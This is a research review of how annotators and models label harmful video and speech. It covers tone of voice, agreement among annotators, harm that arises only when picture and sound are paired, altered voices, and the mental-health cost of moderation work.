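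As a remedy, the researchers trained models to suggest where moderators should look, using passages that moderators had already marked. A window of fixed length moves along the video frame by frame, and a model uses the picture and sound inside it to score that passage against each policy. The first interface showed these scores as line graphs under the video so a moderator could jump to a peak. It covered only seven policies to avoid clutter.

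The second interface turned the scores into suggested segments and covered 18 policies. The researchers set the threshold to catch as many violations as possible while keeping at least 40% of the suggestions correct. The software merged nearby segments, ranked them by score and by the severity of the suspected violation, and displayed only the top few. Moderators could accept or reject each suggestion. Rejections were valuable for training because they confirmed that a passage was harmless, whereas nobody may have watched an unmarked passage.

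The study drew reviewers from pools of 400 generalists and 150 experts, and judged the generalists' decisions against the experts'. On ordinary traffic, the graphs raised the generalists' precision by about 10% and their recall by 1%. Adding the suggested segments raised precision by another 10% and recall by 6%. Recall rose more on videos for which the models produced hints, by 4% with the graphs and a further 14% with the segments. The graphs also shortened reviews of violating videos, by 14% for videos over ten minutes and 20% for videos over half an hour.

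These are relative changes, and Deodhar and colleagues don't give the starting values. A 14% rise in recall could mean going from 50% to 57% or from 80% to 91%. A violation that the expert also missed would count as correctly passed, so the study can't measure how many fleeting violations everyone missed.

Moderators accepted 35% of the suggestions, and 56% of the violating segments they submitted didn't overlap with any suggestion. Deodhar and colleagues take this as a sign that moderators weren't relying blindly on the models. But if moderators had watched only the suggested passages, they would have missed more than half of the segments they marked. At least in this 2022 system, the suggestions were a good place to start looking, but moderators still had to search the rest of the video.

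### Judging only the first minute

Another common way to save time is to judge only the opening of a video, as in a study covered under "How well do models judge harmful video?" that labelled the first 60 seconds. This skips two thirds of a three-minute video and 90% of a ten-minute one. If a brief violation is equally likely to occur at any point, the chance of missing it is about the same as the share of the video skipped. Annotators would always miss the scene at 4:45 in the cartoon, and an uploader who knew the rule could place a violation after the first minute. Annotators would also judge the historian's video harmful, because the rebuttal comes after minute four.

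Cutting videos off early does less damage in a collection of rants such as HateMM. The average hateful video there lasts 2.56 minutes, and 1.71 of those minutes are hateful. A video with exactly those figures has only 51 seconds of other material, so its first minute must include some hate. A later cut-off is safer still. The hate-video classifier in *CLARA* (2026) keeps the first 100 short clips of each video, which shortens fewer than 9% of the videos in HateMM.

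*Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022), a study of religious hatred in Arabic, used a more flexible rule for 3,000 videos. Annotators watched each video until they reached a judgement, which took 1.3 minutes on average, excluding the fastest and slowest quarters. Three people judged each video, and their agreement averaged 0.84 on a scale that gives more weight to accurate annotators.

An annotator can reasonably stop early after judging a video "hateful", provided that nothing later could show the passage to be a quotation or a warning. Stopping early is much riskier when the verdict is "harmless", because one later scene can overturn it. The high agreement among annotators does not rule out this error, since three people who all stop before that scene will agree that the video is harmless.

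A safer rule would let annotators stop once they find a clear violation but require them to watch the whole video before passing it. If only 1 video in 100 is harmful, this saves almost no time, because annotators must watch the other 99 to the end. In HateMM, hateful videos make up 43% of the playing time, so the rule could save a lot of time, provided nobody needs to know where the hateful passages end.

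## What does tone of voice add to the words, and do listeners agree about it?

An annotator who reads a transcript instead of playing a clip saves time, but she doesn't hear how anyone spoke, and delivery alone can change the verdict. Suppose that a man says "Don't worry, I'll take good care of you":

| Delivery | What a listener would probably hear | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, at an even pace | Affection | Harmless |
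| Flat, with "good" drawn out | Sarcasm aimed at somebody who asked for help | Bullying, if the policy covers ridicule |
| Low and slow, with a pause before "good care" | A threat | Threat of violence |
| Hushed and breathy | A sexual advance | Sexual content, or harassment if it is unwelcome |

All four clips have the same eight-word transcript. (ToxiAlert-Bench, covered under "Can models hear harm that is not in the words?", includes clips that are harmful by delivery alone.)

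Paralinguistic cues are everything in a voice other than the words, mainly pitch, loudness, pace, pauses, stress, drawn-out syllables, voice quality such as breathiness, and sounds such as laughter or sobbing. In *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)*, Castro, Hazarika and colleagues (2019) give the example "You did really well", which turns sarcastic when the speaker stresses "really". They also cite earlier research that found slower speech and greater intensity to be probable signs of sarcasm.

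A plain transcript loses nearly all of what tone of voice adds. A careful transcriber can note laughter in brackets or put a stressed word in italics, and a timestamp for each word would preserve pace and pauses. But ordinary writing has no way to record pitch, loudness or breathiness, which account for much of the effect shown in the table above.

*MuSaG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) tested how much people gain from hearing the voice, using 214 statements from German satirical television shows, about nine seconds long on average. Three people watched each clip with sound and labelled it sarcastic or not, and all three agreed on 155 clips. Other annotators judged the same statements from the transcript, the sound or the silent picture alone. Measured against the unanimous labels, F1 was 86% for readers, 88% for listeners and 69% for viewers of the silent picture. Kappa was 0.53 for readers,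 0.68 for listeners and 0.31 for viewers.

Hearing the voice made the verdicts more consistent but hardly more accurate. The two-point gain in accuracy amounts to about three of the 155 clips. The test probably understates the value of tone, because satirists write jokes that work as text, while bullying in a voice chat is unscripted and may depend more on how the words are said.

### How two speech datasets define harm

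*DeToxy* (Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues, 2021) counted an English utterance as toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". Three professional annotators judged about 2.07 million utterances from eleven public speech collections, using both audio and transcript, and the majority judgment became the label. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.76 (kappa). They found 5,077 toxic utterances, or about one in 400. The recordings total some 2,770 hours, so if all three annotators played everything once, their combined listening time was about 98 minutes per toxic utterance.

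Ghosh and colleagues used a text classifier to choose the collections, keeping those in which it flagged at least 10% of the utterances. Annotators confirmed only about 3% of the utterances or less in each collection, so at least two thirds of the flags must have been false alarms.

A kappa of 0.76 is high for a judgement about harm, but it doesn't show that listeners agree about tone. The annotators also had the words to judge by, and they may have agreed mostly about those.

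Costa-jussà and colleagues first asked the MuTox annotators whether an utterance contained toxicity, which could be profanity, hate speech, pornographic language, or violent or bullying language. If it did, the annotators said whether the toxicity came from specific words or from the effect on the listener. If they chose the effect on the listener, they had three options: an aggressive raising of the voice, an aggressive tone, or a threat, which could be veiled. "I hate this movie!" did not count, because the hatred isn't directed at people.

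The dataset has 20,000 utterances each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. Annotators called 16% of the English clips and 19% of the Spanish ones toxic, and chose "cannot say" for 2 to 3%. The instructions probably led them to focus on words, since the team defined all four kinds of toxicity as kinds of language and pointed annotators to a list of toxic words to speed up their decisions. Costa-jussà and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed, but a second team with some of the same researchers later measured how often people disagree about these clips.

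### Listening first: the second labelling of MuTox

In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) relabelled 1,954 of the English and Spanish clips to find out whether classifiers wrongly flag harmless speech that mentions groups such as women or Muslims. Three of the researchers, all native or near-native speakers, labelled the clips in each language. Between them they knew American and British English and Cuban, European and Rioplatense Spanish.

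In the first stage, each annotator worked alone. She played the clip, answered whether it contained toxicity (yes, no or cannot say), and marked any groups that the speaker mentioned. She opened the automatic transcript only after that, and corrected it for the 21% of clips that needed it. She spent 30 to 45 seconds on each clip. MuTox clips average about four seconds, so the work took roughly eight to twelve times the playing time, including marking groups and correcting transcripts.

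In the second stage, each annotator, working alone, reviewed the majority verdicts and flagged those she disagreed with. Clips on which all three had answered differently went to the third stage automatically. In the third stage, the three annotators for each language met to discuss the flagged clips, and whoever had flagged a clip explained why.

After the first stage, all three annotators agreed on toxicity for 66% of the clips, two of the three agreed on another 32%, and all three differed on 2%. They sent 7% of the clips to discussion. At the end, they labelled 40 clips "cannot say", meaning they agreed nobody could tell, and reached no consensus on 8. These 48 clips make up 2.5% of the total.

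Bell and colleagues recommend that annotators concentrate on the audio, partly because speech recognisers make mistakes when they fill in unclear passages. They report that many seemingly ambiguous clips became clearer when the group considered the original sound. But they don't say how many, and no comparison group judged the clips from the transcript first, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

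The annotators needed these discussions mainly because the clips lacked context. They could not tell whether a speaker who said "you fuckers" was joking, or what a Spanish speaker meant by a "monster" created in the Middle East. In another clip, a speaker says that you have to stop being gay for God to be okay with you, which could be the speaker's own view or a report of what other people say. The annotators eventually labeled it toxic. Many clips came from sermons and Bible readings, in which a violent sentence may be a quotation. Longer clips would often help more than listening more closely for tone, but they would also take longer to play.

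Group meetings let the annotators share cultural knowledge and refine the guidelines. For example, they agreed that a description of violence, such as a news report, is not itself violent language. Bell and colleagues warn that developers may dismiss such distinctions as noise when crowdworkers judge each clip once and a majority vote decides the label.

They also advise against fully automated labelling. They argue that most clips are somewhat ambiguous, and that automation alone is unlikely to capture the possible readings and the political and historical background. Their figures only partly support this, since the annotators were unanimous on two thirds of the clips and discussed only one in fourteen. The researchers didn't test whether a model could label the undisputed majority. Giving a model only those clips would be difficult in practice, because three people had to judge every clip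 before anyone knew which ones were disputed.

### Agreement about emotion and sarcasm

Agreement falls when annotators have to name the emotion in a voice. For *IEMOCAP*, Busso and colleagues (2008) recorded ten actors in conversation and divided the dialogue into 10,039 turns averaging 4.5 seconds. Three students judged each turn from the video and sound, with the earlier dialogue available, and chose among nine emotions or wrote in their own. Kappa was 0.27, and a quarter of the turns had no majority emotion. Some of the disagreement came from overlapping categories. In turns that most annotators labeled as anger, about 17% of the votes went to frustration. Merging happiness with excitement and grouping the rare emotions raised kappa only to 0.35.

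The actors often disagreed with the students. In *The expression and perception of emotions*, Busso and Narayanan (2008) had six actors label their own improvised scenes. Adding an actor's labels to the students' lowered kappa each time, from 0.34 to 0.32 on average. The actors matched the students' majority verdict on 60% of the turns, while individual students matched it on 79%. The comparison favours the students because their own votes made up the majority, but it suggests that extra listeners mostly give a more stable record of how a voice comes across. If a policy depends on whether the speaker meant a threat or a joke, adding more listeners may not resolve that.

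MSP-Podcast, a collection of emotional speech from podcasts, shows how many judgements developers may collect in response. One release has 151,654 clips totalling over 237 hours, according to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026). *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) says that at least five people judged each clip, which makes over 750,000 judgements and nearly 1,200 hours of playing time. Even so, *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024) reports that many clips have no consensus emotion.

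Measured agreement about sarcasm depends heavily on the sample. Castro and colleagues built MUStARD, a collection of short clips from television comedies. Two graduate students labelled 5,884 clips from *The Big Bang Theory* with a kappa of 0.15, which rose to 0.23 after they discussed 20 of the clips and tried again. On 624 clips from other sources, they reached 0.59. The first kappa understates how often they agreed, because both students had called 98% of the clips non-sarcastic. When nearly every item belongs to one class, a few disagreements can lower kappa a lot.

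A third annotator rewatched all the disputed clips and made the final decision. The students could also watch the preceding dialogue when they needed it. In the finished dataset, that dialogue averages 14 seconds and the line itself averages 5, so watching both takes almost four times as long as watching the line alone.

Annotators don't agree much better about sarcasm in text than in video. *Yor-Sarc* (2026) lists kappas of 0.56 to 0.62 for written English and reports 0.77 for written Yoruba. On video, the MuSaG annotators reached 0.62, and those who extended MUStARD in *Sarcasm in Sight and Sound* (2023) reached 0.74, though their work took longer than planned. Emotion in text also takes several people to label. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) reports that each Reddit comment in GoEmotions had three to five annotators, with two more added if no two agreed. Annotators therefore don't clearly disagree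 more about speech than about text. Speech costs more to label because each extra annotator has to play the clip.

Listeners agree more when the question is simpler and the emotion is performed more clearly. Three annotators who sorted Vietnamese speech into angry, calm and panicked reached a kappa of 0.86 in *Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026). Two annotators of acted Danish speech reached 0.71 in *EmoTale* (2025). A safety team that needs to know only whether a speaker sounds threatening should ask annotators that, without asking them to distinguish anger from frustration.

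### What low agreement costs

Suppose that each annotator gives the right verdict on a clip with probability p, independently of the others. With an odd number n of annotators, the majority is wrong when fewer than half of them are right:

$$E_n = \sum_{k=0}^{(n-1)/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If half the clips are harmful and annotators make both kinds of mistake equally often, the kappa between any two of them is (2p − 1)². The table gives the error of the majority verdict under these assumptions:

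| Accuracy of each annotator | Kappa | 1 judgement | 3 judgements | 5 judgements | 9 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Nine annotators who are each right 70% of the time do about as well together as one who is right 90% of the time. At the ToxicTone annotators' rate of 15.6 seconds per judgement, labelling 10,000 clips takes 43 hours with one judgement per clip and 390 hours with nine.

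Developers can save some of this time by collecting a third judgement only when the first two differ. This gives the same verdict as three votes on every clip, but takes on average 2.18 judgements per clip at 90% accuracy and 2.42 at 70%. The saving is smaller for ambiguous clips, because the first two judgements differ more often.

Extra votes don't help when all the annotators miss the same cue, such as a mocking intonation. For each language, a developer therefore has to recruit listeners who know it, and preferably know the speaker's variety of it. Costa-jussà and colleagues used annotators with native-level skills for each of the 30 languages in MuTox. When they selected clips in languages that an English toxicity classifier didn't support, they could run it on matching English sentences instead, but a translation of the words doesn't help anyone judge the tone.

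### When a transcript is enough

If somebody shouts a racial slur, the transcript is usually enough to label the clip, and reading it is far cheaper than listening. Several results suggest that such cases are common. The ToxicTone annotators blamed specific words far more often than a threatening tone, and people who read the MuSaG transcripts did almost as well as those who listened. A text classifier that Ghosh and colleagues trained on DeToxy's accurate transcripts reached an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.88 for their best audio model.

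The transcript has to be accurate, though. In 2021, the same approach scored at most 0.74 when Ghosh and colleagues used automatic transcripts with word error rates of 27 to 43%. Speech recognition has improved since then. Bell and colleagues found that correcting the automatic transcripts of the MuTox clips improved the text classifiers only slightly, but they caution that this may not hold for languages in which recognisers make more mistakes.

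None of this evidence shows what share of harmful speech a reader would catch from the transcript alone. MuSaG comes closest, with readers scoring about 86%, but it tested scripted sarcasm rather than harm. ToxicTone and MuTox used text classifiers to preselect their clips, which favours clips with harmful words, and the DeToxy annotators saw the transcript while they listened.

Measuring the share properly would require a random sample of speech, with one group labelling it from transcripts and another by ear. Harm is rare, so the sample would have to be large. At DeToxy's rate of one toxic utterance in 400, annotators would have to hear about 41,000 clips to find 100 toxic ones. With three judgements per clip at ToxicTone's pace, the listening group alone would need about 530 hours. Sampling from a hostile voice chat would yield examples much faster, but the result would apply only to similar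 places.

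## What changes when sound and picture must be judged together?

A video adds a picture to the voice, and the annotator has to decide what the two mean together. They can relate in four ways:

| Relation | Picture | Sound | Picture alone | Sound alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both show the same harm | One man beats another | "I'll kill you", and blows | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
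| One settles what the other leaves open | A blurred, shaking street | An explosion | Unclear | Harmful | Harmful |
| They contradict each other | A stabbing | A director gives instructions and calls "cut" | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| Only the pairing is harmful | Families of a minority in a street | "They multiply every year" | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |

If both streams contain the same harm, an annotator can work from whichever is quicker to check, usually a few stills or a transcript. If the picture is unclear, she knows she needs the sound. It is more dangerous when the sound contradicts the picture, because an annotator who saw only the picture of the stabbing would confidently mislabel it. When only the pairing is harmful, a colleague who checked only the other stream would make the same mistake just as confidently.

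Published examples don't always separate these cases. *MM-HSD* (Céspedes-Sarrias, Collado-Capell and colleagues, 2025) describes a HateMM video of a Ku Klux Klan gathering. The picture could come from a documentary, but the voiceover says "we must always segregate". *MM-HSD* presents the combination of picture and sound as what makes the video hateful. However, the voiceover would be hateful over any picture, so the sound alone is enough to judge the video.

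### A two-by-two example

Four invented clips combine two pictures with two spoken lines:

| | Rabbits in a field | Families of a minority in a street |
|---|---|---|
| "They multiply every year" | Harmless | Harmful: it likens people to vermin |
| "Good morning, everyone" | Harmless | Harmless |

Suppose one annotator watches the clips without sound and another listens without the picture. The watcher sees the families in one harmful clip and one harmless clip, so any single label for that picture is wrong for one of them. The listener has the same problem with "they multiply every year". If the clips are equally common, neither annotator can label more than three out of four correctly, and they could get the same score by calling every clip harmless and missing all the harm.

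Combining their verdicts doesn't help, since both would honestly call the harmful clip "harmless". They could instead flag anything that might be harmful in some combination, and the developer could count a clip as harmful when both flag it. This works for these four clips only because the table contains a single harmful pairing.

A second line, "finish the whole packet", is harmless over sweets and dangerous over sleeping pills. The watcher flags the families and the pills, and the listener flags both lines. Both would therefore flag a harmless clip that plays "finish the whole packet" over a family sharing a bag of crisps. With n harmful pairings, n pictures and n lines make n² combinations that both annotators flag, and only n of those are harmful. If all combinations are equally common, precision is 1/n, so with ten pairings, nine out of ten joint flags are wrong.

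It is cheaper and safer for one person to watch and listen at the same time than for two annotators to describe the picture and the sound separately for a third person to compare. Splitting the work means playing a ninety-second clip for 180 seconds in total, and the third person still has to make the judgement. The watcher would also have to guess which details matter without hearing the sound. If she writes "people in a street", the third person will miss the harm.

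Céspedes-Sarrias and colleagues cite a similar example from earlier research. "They shot another hamster" is harmless, but "they shot another monkey" can be hateful if "monkey" is used as a racial slur, and the annotator needs the picture to tell whether the word is used that way.

### Events outside the frame

The camera may not show the event that matters. A two-minute video of an empty hallway may be a recording of an assault if screams come from behind a closed door. The screams could also come from a horror film on television, so the annotator may have to keep listening for a clue such as music or a familiar line of dialogue.

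Sound can also make a violent picture harmless. If a director calls "cut" and the victim gets up laughing, the stabbing was staged. The call usually comes at the end of a take, so an annotator who mutes the clip or stops at the first blow would miss it. (Whether the clip is then harmless depends on the policy, since some policies also restrict graphic fiction.)

Many collections of violent video can't be used to study either case because they have little or no usable sound. Wu, Liu and colleagues compared six earlier collections in *Not only Look, but also Listen* (2020). Three had no audio, including UCF-Crime, which has 128 hours of surveillance footage. In another two, quite a few videos were silent or had only background music.

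Their own dataset, XD-Violence, contains 4,754 videos from films and YouTube, all with sound. The videos total 217 hours, and about half are violent. The labels cover abuse, car accidents, explosions, fighting, riots and shootings. The shaking street in the first table adapts their example of footage that is too unsteady to interpret but has an audible explosion.

Wu and colleagues trained a model to find violent moments in video and measured its average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Sound alone scored much lower than the picture alone, but adding sound to the ordinary colour picture raised the score by 3.2 percentage points. The full model reached 78.6%.

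That gain probably understates how often a person needs the sound. The researchers removed videos that were silent or ambiguous, or that had only background sound. They also left violence that is mainly audible, such as screaming, for future work. XD-Violence is therefore least likely to contain clips like a dull hallway with screams behind a door. It also can't be used to test the effect of hearing "cut", because it labels staged fights from films as violent.

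### When the sound does not belong to the picture

Someone can also cause harm by combining a picture with sound from somewhere else. Suppose an uploader takes real footage of a peaceful march and adds real chants of "burn it down" from another rally. Neither recording contains any trace of synthesis. An annotator can look for claps that don't match the hands, or an indoor echo on an outdoor street, but she can't check lip movements in a distant shot. She may have to search for the original footage, which could take far longer than playing the clip.

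A mismatch between sound and picture is not enough to label a video harmful. Throughout a dubbed film, the actors' lip movements don't match the words, and nobody is deceived. But a dishonest dub can make someone who is discussing the harvest appear to threaten people. To tell the difference, an annotator would usually need to hear the original speech and understand the language.

Synthetic speech may have no visible mismatch with the picture. Voice conversion replaces the speaker's voice with another but keeps the words and their timing, so the lip movements still match. Text-to-speech software generates a new recording from text in a chosen person's voice.

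#### Can people notice an altered voice?

In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested 80 people in person. Each participant judged 30 clips of American politicians and newscasters, lasting 11 or 23 seconds, and could replay them. Half the clips were authentic. Of the other 15, two had only the voice altered, four only the face or lips, and nine both sound and picture. The researchers had discarded fakes with obvious faults, such as lips visibly out of step with the sound.

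The participants included 31 hearing people and 17 deaf people without cochlear implants. The deaf participants saw the same picture but had little or no access to the sound, which makes them a rough substitute for annotators who only watch:

| Type of clip | Hearing: called fake | Deaf: called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Altered voice, real picture | 90.3% | 41.2% |
| Altered picture, real voice | 85.5% | 86.8% |
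| Both altered | 87.1% | 85.0% |
| Authentic | 11.2% | 33.3% |

The 41.2% is very weak evidence of detection, because the deaf participants also called a third of the authentic clips fake, and the difference between the two rates wasn't statistically significant. They had no cues to judge by when only the voice had changed, but they did as well as hearing people when the picture had changed too.

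The altered-voice result for deaf participants rests on only 34 judgements, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 58%. Deaf viewers may also have more practice at reading lips and faces than a hearing annotator with the sound off. The annotator could therefore do worse on altered pictures, but practice could hardly explain the failure on altered voices. Captions wouldn't solve the problem. Pasternak and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with only a transcript detected fake speech at close to chance level.

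Careful checking took about 94 seconds per clip (62.5 hours of interviews for 2,400 judgements), though that includes the time participants spent explaining each answer. Even with that care, if only one clip in a hundred were fake, about one in fourteen of the clips a hearing annotator flagged would be fake.

People did much worse in an online experiment reported in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). In it, 110 crowdworkers judged 40 videos from each of two collections of deepfakes (recordings generated or altered by software to imitate real people). Half the videos were real, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The crowdworkers reached 63.3% on one collection and 59.5% on the other.

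After each answer, the website told participants whether the video was real. When they judged the same videos again in a new order, their accuracy rose to only about 68% on both collections, even though they had already been told the correct answers. They changed their verdicts on 28% of the videos in one collection and 33% in the other, sometimes from right to wrong. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

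The gap between the two experiments may come from the clips, the methods of forgery or the setting. Participants who have to explain every answer to a researcher probably pay closer attention than crowdworkers alone at home. Commercial labelling is usually closer to the crowdworkers' setting, so the 88% overall accuracy of Pasternak and colleagues' hearing participants is an optimistic figure for planning a project. Neither experiment tested real footage paired with real sound from another event, or dishonest dubbing.

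The label "fake" is too coarse for a dataset that needs to record mismatches between sound and picture. In *Unmasking Illusions*, a 2024 experiment, participants who called a video fake also said whether the picture, the sound or both had been altered. For the sound, they could report whether it had been manipulated or was out of sync. Collecting these answers in the same viewing takes little extra effort, but they don't show whether the clip is harmful. A cloned voice in an obvious parody and one in a fraudulent appeal for money could get the same answers.

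### Which stream carries the hate?

Some hate-video datasets record where annotators found the hate. *MultiHateClip* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,000 English videos from YouTube and 1,000 Chinese videos from Bilibili, none longer than a minute. Two annotators classed each video as hateful, offensive or normal, and a third joined if they disagreed. For hateful and offensive videos, annotators also marked the offending passage, its target and the streams that contributed to the hate or offence.

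The researchers expected annotators to spend 30 to 40 minutes a day on about 30 videos. That is 60 to 80 seconds to give all four answers for a video of about 33 seconds, or roughly twice its length. The planned pace is similar to that of HateMM's annotators on longer videos, so asking which stream carries the hate needn't add much time.

Adding up the published counts for both languages gives the following picture of the 660 hateful and offensive videos:

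| Streams that annotators marked | Videos | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 166 | 25% |
| Picture only | 18 | 3% |
| Audio only | 3 | 0.5% |
| Text and picture | 156 | 24% |
| Text and audio | 108 | 16% |
| Picture and audio | 3 | 0.5% |
| All three | 206 | 31% |

"Text" includes the title and the transcript, so spoken words count as text. That helps explain why annotators so rarely marked audio alone. It also means "text and picture" can describe a spoken line over a picture, as in the rabbit example.

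Words contributed in 96% of the videos, but the way the videos were selected favoured words, as it did in ToxicTone. The researchers searched for gender-related terms of abuse, then had ChatGPT-3.5 sort the results by title and transcript. These two steps would probably have missed most videos that make a hateful point by combining innocent words with an innocent picture.

#### Agreement on hateful and implicitly hateful material

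Hate that depends on context should be harder to agree on, but the published figures only partly bear this out:

| Dataset | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MultiHateClip, English | Hateful, offensive or normal? | 0.62 |
| MultiHateClip, Chinese | Hateful, offensive or normal? | 0.51 |
| MultiHateClip, English | Hateful or offensive, against normal | 0.72 |
| MultiHateClip, Chinese | Hateful or offensive, against normal | 0.66 |
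| MexHat, Mexican Spanish | Hateful, offensive or neither? | 0.42 |
| HateMM, English | Hateful or not? | 0.63 |

These agreement figures are all kappas. Merging "hateful" with "offensive" raises agreement in both languages of MultiHateClip, so annotators disagree partly about how bad a video is. *MexHat* (2026) settled disagreements by keeping the more serious label, to guarantee enough examples of each class. This avoids the need for a third judgement, but any clip that one of the two annotators wrongly called hateful stays labelled hateful in the final dataset.

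For *ImpliHateVid*, Rehman, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) collected videos specifically for implicit hate, which conveys prejudice through hints, coded language or context. The dataset has 509 implicitly hateful videos, 500 explicitly hateful ones and 1,000 without hate. They don't report agreement between annotators, which matters because the category is so open to dispute. Their example of implicit hate is a remark about liberals getting away with political violence, but their definition of hate doesn't list political views among its characteristics, although the list is not exhaustive.

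In *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021), trained annotators labelled tweets that combined text with a still image. Their overall kappa was 0.40, and they agreed more often about implicit hate than about explicit hate. One possible reason is that the guidelines explained implicit hate at greater length. Another is that annotators often couldn't tell whether a slur was an attack or a reclaimed term. Better guidelines may therefore be a cheaper remedy than more annotators, at least for some of these cases.

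### How often is only the pairing harmful?

In MultiHateClip, annotators marked the picture together with text or audio in 365 of the 660 videos, or 55%. If those marks are correct, at most 55% of the videos can depend on pairing a picture with words or sound.

The true share could be anywhere between zero and 55%, because annotators marked the streams that contributed without saying whether each was necessary. A video of a man shouting a slur while making an obscene gesture would count under several streams, though the slur alone is enough. The true share in this collection is probably well below 55%, since the researchers selected videos by their words. The same problem affects the finding, covered under "How well do models judge harmful video?", that 89% of the risky videos in one set had signals in several modalities.

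*DeHate*, a collection of 6,689 videos, records which streams contribute to the hate and whether it is explicit or implicit. That is more helpful, because videos whose hate depends on a pairing of streams should mostly be labeled implicit. But much implicit hate is purely verbal, and a stream can contribute to the hate without being necessary for it.

Classifier results also can't settle whether the pairing of sound and picture matters. Das and colleagues raised macro-F1 on HateMM by about 5.7% by using all the streams instead of the best single one. A model could gain that much by catching some videos from the speech alone and others from the picture alone, even if the pairing mattered in none of them.

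ImpliHateVid gives the most suggestive evidence that combining text, images and audio helps detect implicit hate. Rehman and colleagues' model had an F1 of 0.30 with text alone, 0.31 with images alone, 0.46 with audio alone and 0.66 with all three. However, every combination of two did worse than audio alone, which is hard to explain if the model was learning how the three relate to each other. On explicit hate, the model scored lower with all three than with text alone (0.57 against 0.64). The test set contained only about a hundred implicitly hateful videos, so some of this may be due to chance or unstable training.

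A direct test would give the same videos to three separate groups. One would watch without sound, one would listen without the picture, and one would have both. Researchers could then count the videos that only the third group found harmful. Scott and colleagues used a similar design for sarcasm in MuSaG. The 660 hateful and offensive videos in MultiHateClip average 31 seconds. If each group had three annotators, and each annotator took twice the playing time, the test would take about 100 hours of annotator time. Adding an equal number of normal videos, so that annotators don't expect hate every time, would roughly double that.

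Even this test would measure only the pairings found by a search for abusive words. To find the others, researchers would have to start from a random sample of uploads and pay annotators to play thousands of harmless ones with the sound on.

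## Does watching and listening harm annotators more than reading, and what does protection cost?

An annotator who plays every clip in full, with the sound on, sees and hears all the disturbing material. Moderators report serious distress from such work, but no published study appears to compare the harm from video, audio and text directly, so the evidence that video is worse is indirect.

### Mental health among moderators

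*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day sorting potentially distressing material. On standard questionnaires, 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% above the cut-off for depression. Among the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma, the PTSD figure was 47.8%.

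The researchers also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled ordinary data or did technical support. This time, trained interviewers also assessed everyone. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but the interviewers found that only one currently had the disorder. The 26% in the international sample may also be too high, since nobody interviewed those moderators.

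The interviewers still rated the American moderators' PTSD symptoms as clearly more severe than the comparison group's, though mild on average. They found a current mood disorder in three moderators and in nobody from the comparison group. Gauthier and colleagues report this as a risk eight times as high, but the estimate is based on only three cases. Hazardous drinking was more common in the comparison group (10 of 26 people, against 2 of 19 moderators).

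Nobody assessed the moderators before they started the job, so the study can't show that moderation caused their symptoms. Moderators who volunteered may also differ from those who didn't. This is less of a concern in Spence and DeMarco (2025), *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, because 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company took part. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the survey replicated an earlier one in which 53% of moderators reported clinical levels of distress, and distress generally rose with exposure in both.

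In Gauthier and colleagues' own samples, daily hours of exposure did not clearly predict PTSD or depression. Negative thoughts, stress and avoidant coping did, and moderators who thought poorly of their workplace culture were more depressed. Most participants spent about four hours a day or less on distressing content, possibly because employers capped it, so the result doesn't show that eight hours would be safe.

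### Is video worse than text?

Gauthier and colleagues recruited people who "see, hear, or read" distressing content, but they did not report separate results for seeing, hearing and reading. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) write that videos are more memorable than photos or text and stir stronger emotions than images. They cite earlier research for this and don't test it.

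Replaying is a more concrete reason to expect greater harm. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) quotes a press account of moderators who had to pause, rewind and zoom in to see what was happening. Labelling segments requires even more replaying. If each annotator watches a beating three times to mark where it begins and ends, and the dataset needs five judgements, the label requires fifteen viewings. Someone marking the same event in a written account can underline the sentence as she reads it.

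Text also harms people. Das, Dang and Lease mention annotators who had nightmares after labelling news articles for a fairly benign task. *HateBuffer* (2025) modifies hateful text to protect the moderators who read it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes similar risks for red-teamers, who provoke AI models into producing harmful content and document it.

A direct test would randomly assign annotators to watch, hear or read about the same events, and would measure distress both per hour and per label, since the two could differ. If an hour of video is as distressing as an hour of text, video still causes more distress per label because each label takes longer.

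### Greyscale, blur and other filters

Platforms try to make the material less disturbing before it reaches moderators. In 2019, Facebook gave its moderators settings to blur pictures and mute sound. *AURA* (2024) lists other measures researchers have explored, such as greyscale, blocked faces, playback speed controls and a game of Tetris after viewing. Greyscale is meant to make blood less striking, and blur hides wounds and facial expressions.

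In the first trial, described in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) had moderators in Google's live review queues work with unaltered images for two weeks and then altered ones for another two. Greyscale improved positive mood among 76 moderators, while blur lowered it among 37 others, who found the blurring frustrating. Neither changed negative mood. The moderators knew how the images had been altered, so some of greyscale's benefit may come from expecting it to help.

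Das, Dang and Lease tested whether moderators do better when they can lift the blur themselves. Crowdworkers each sorted nine still images into sexual, graphic or safe content, using one of six displays:

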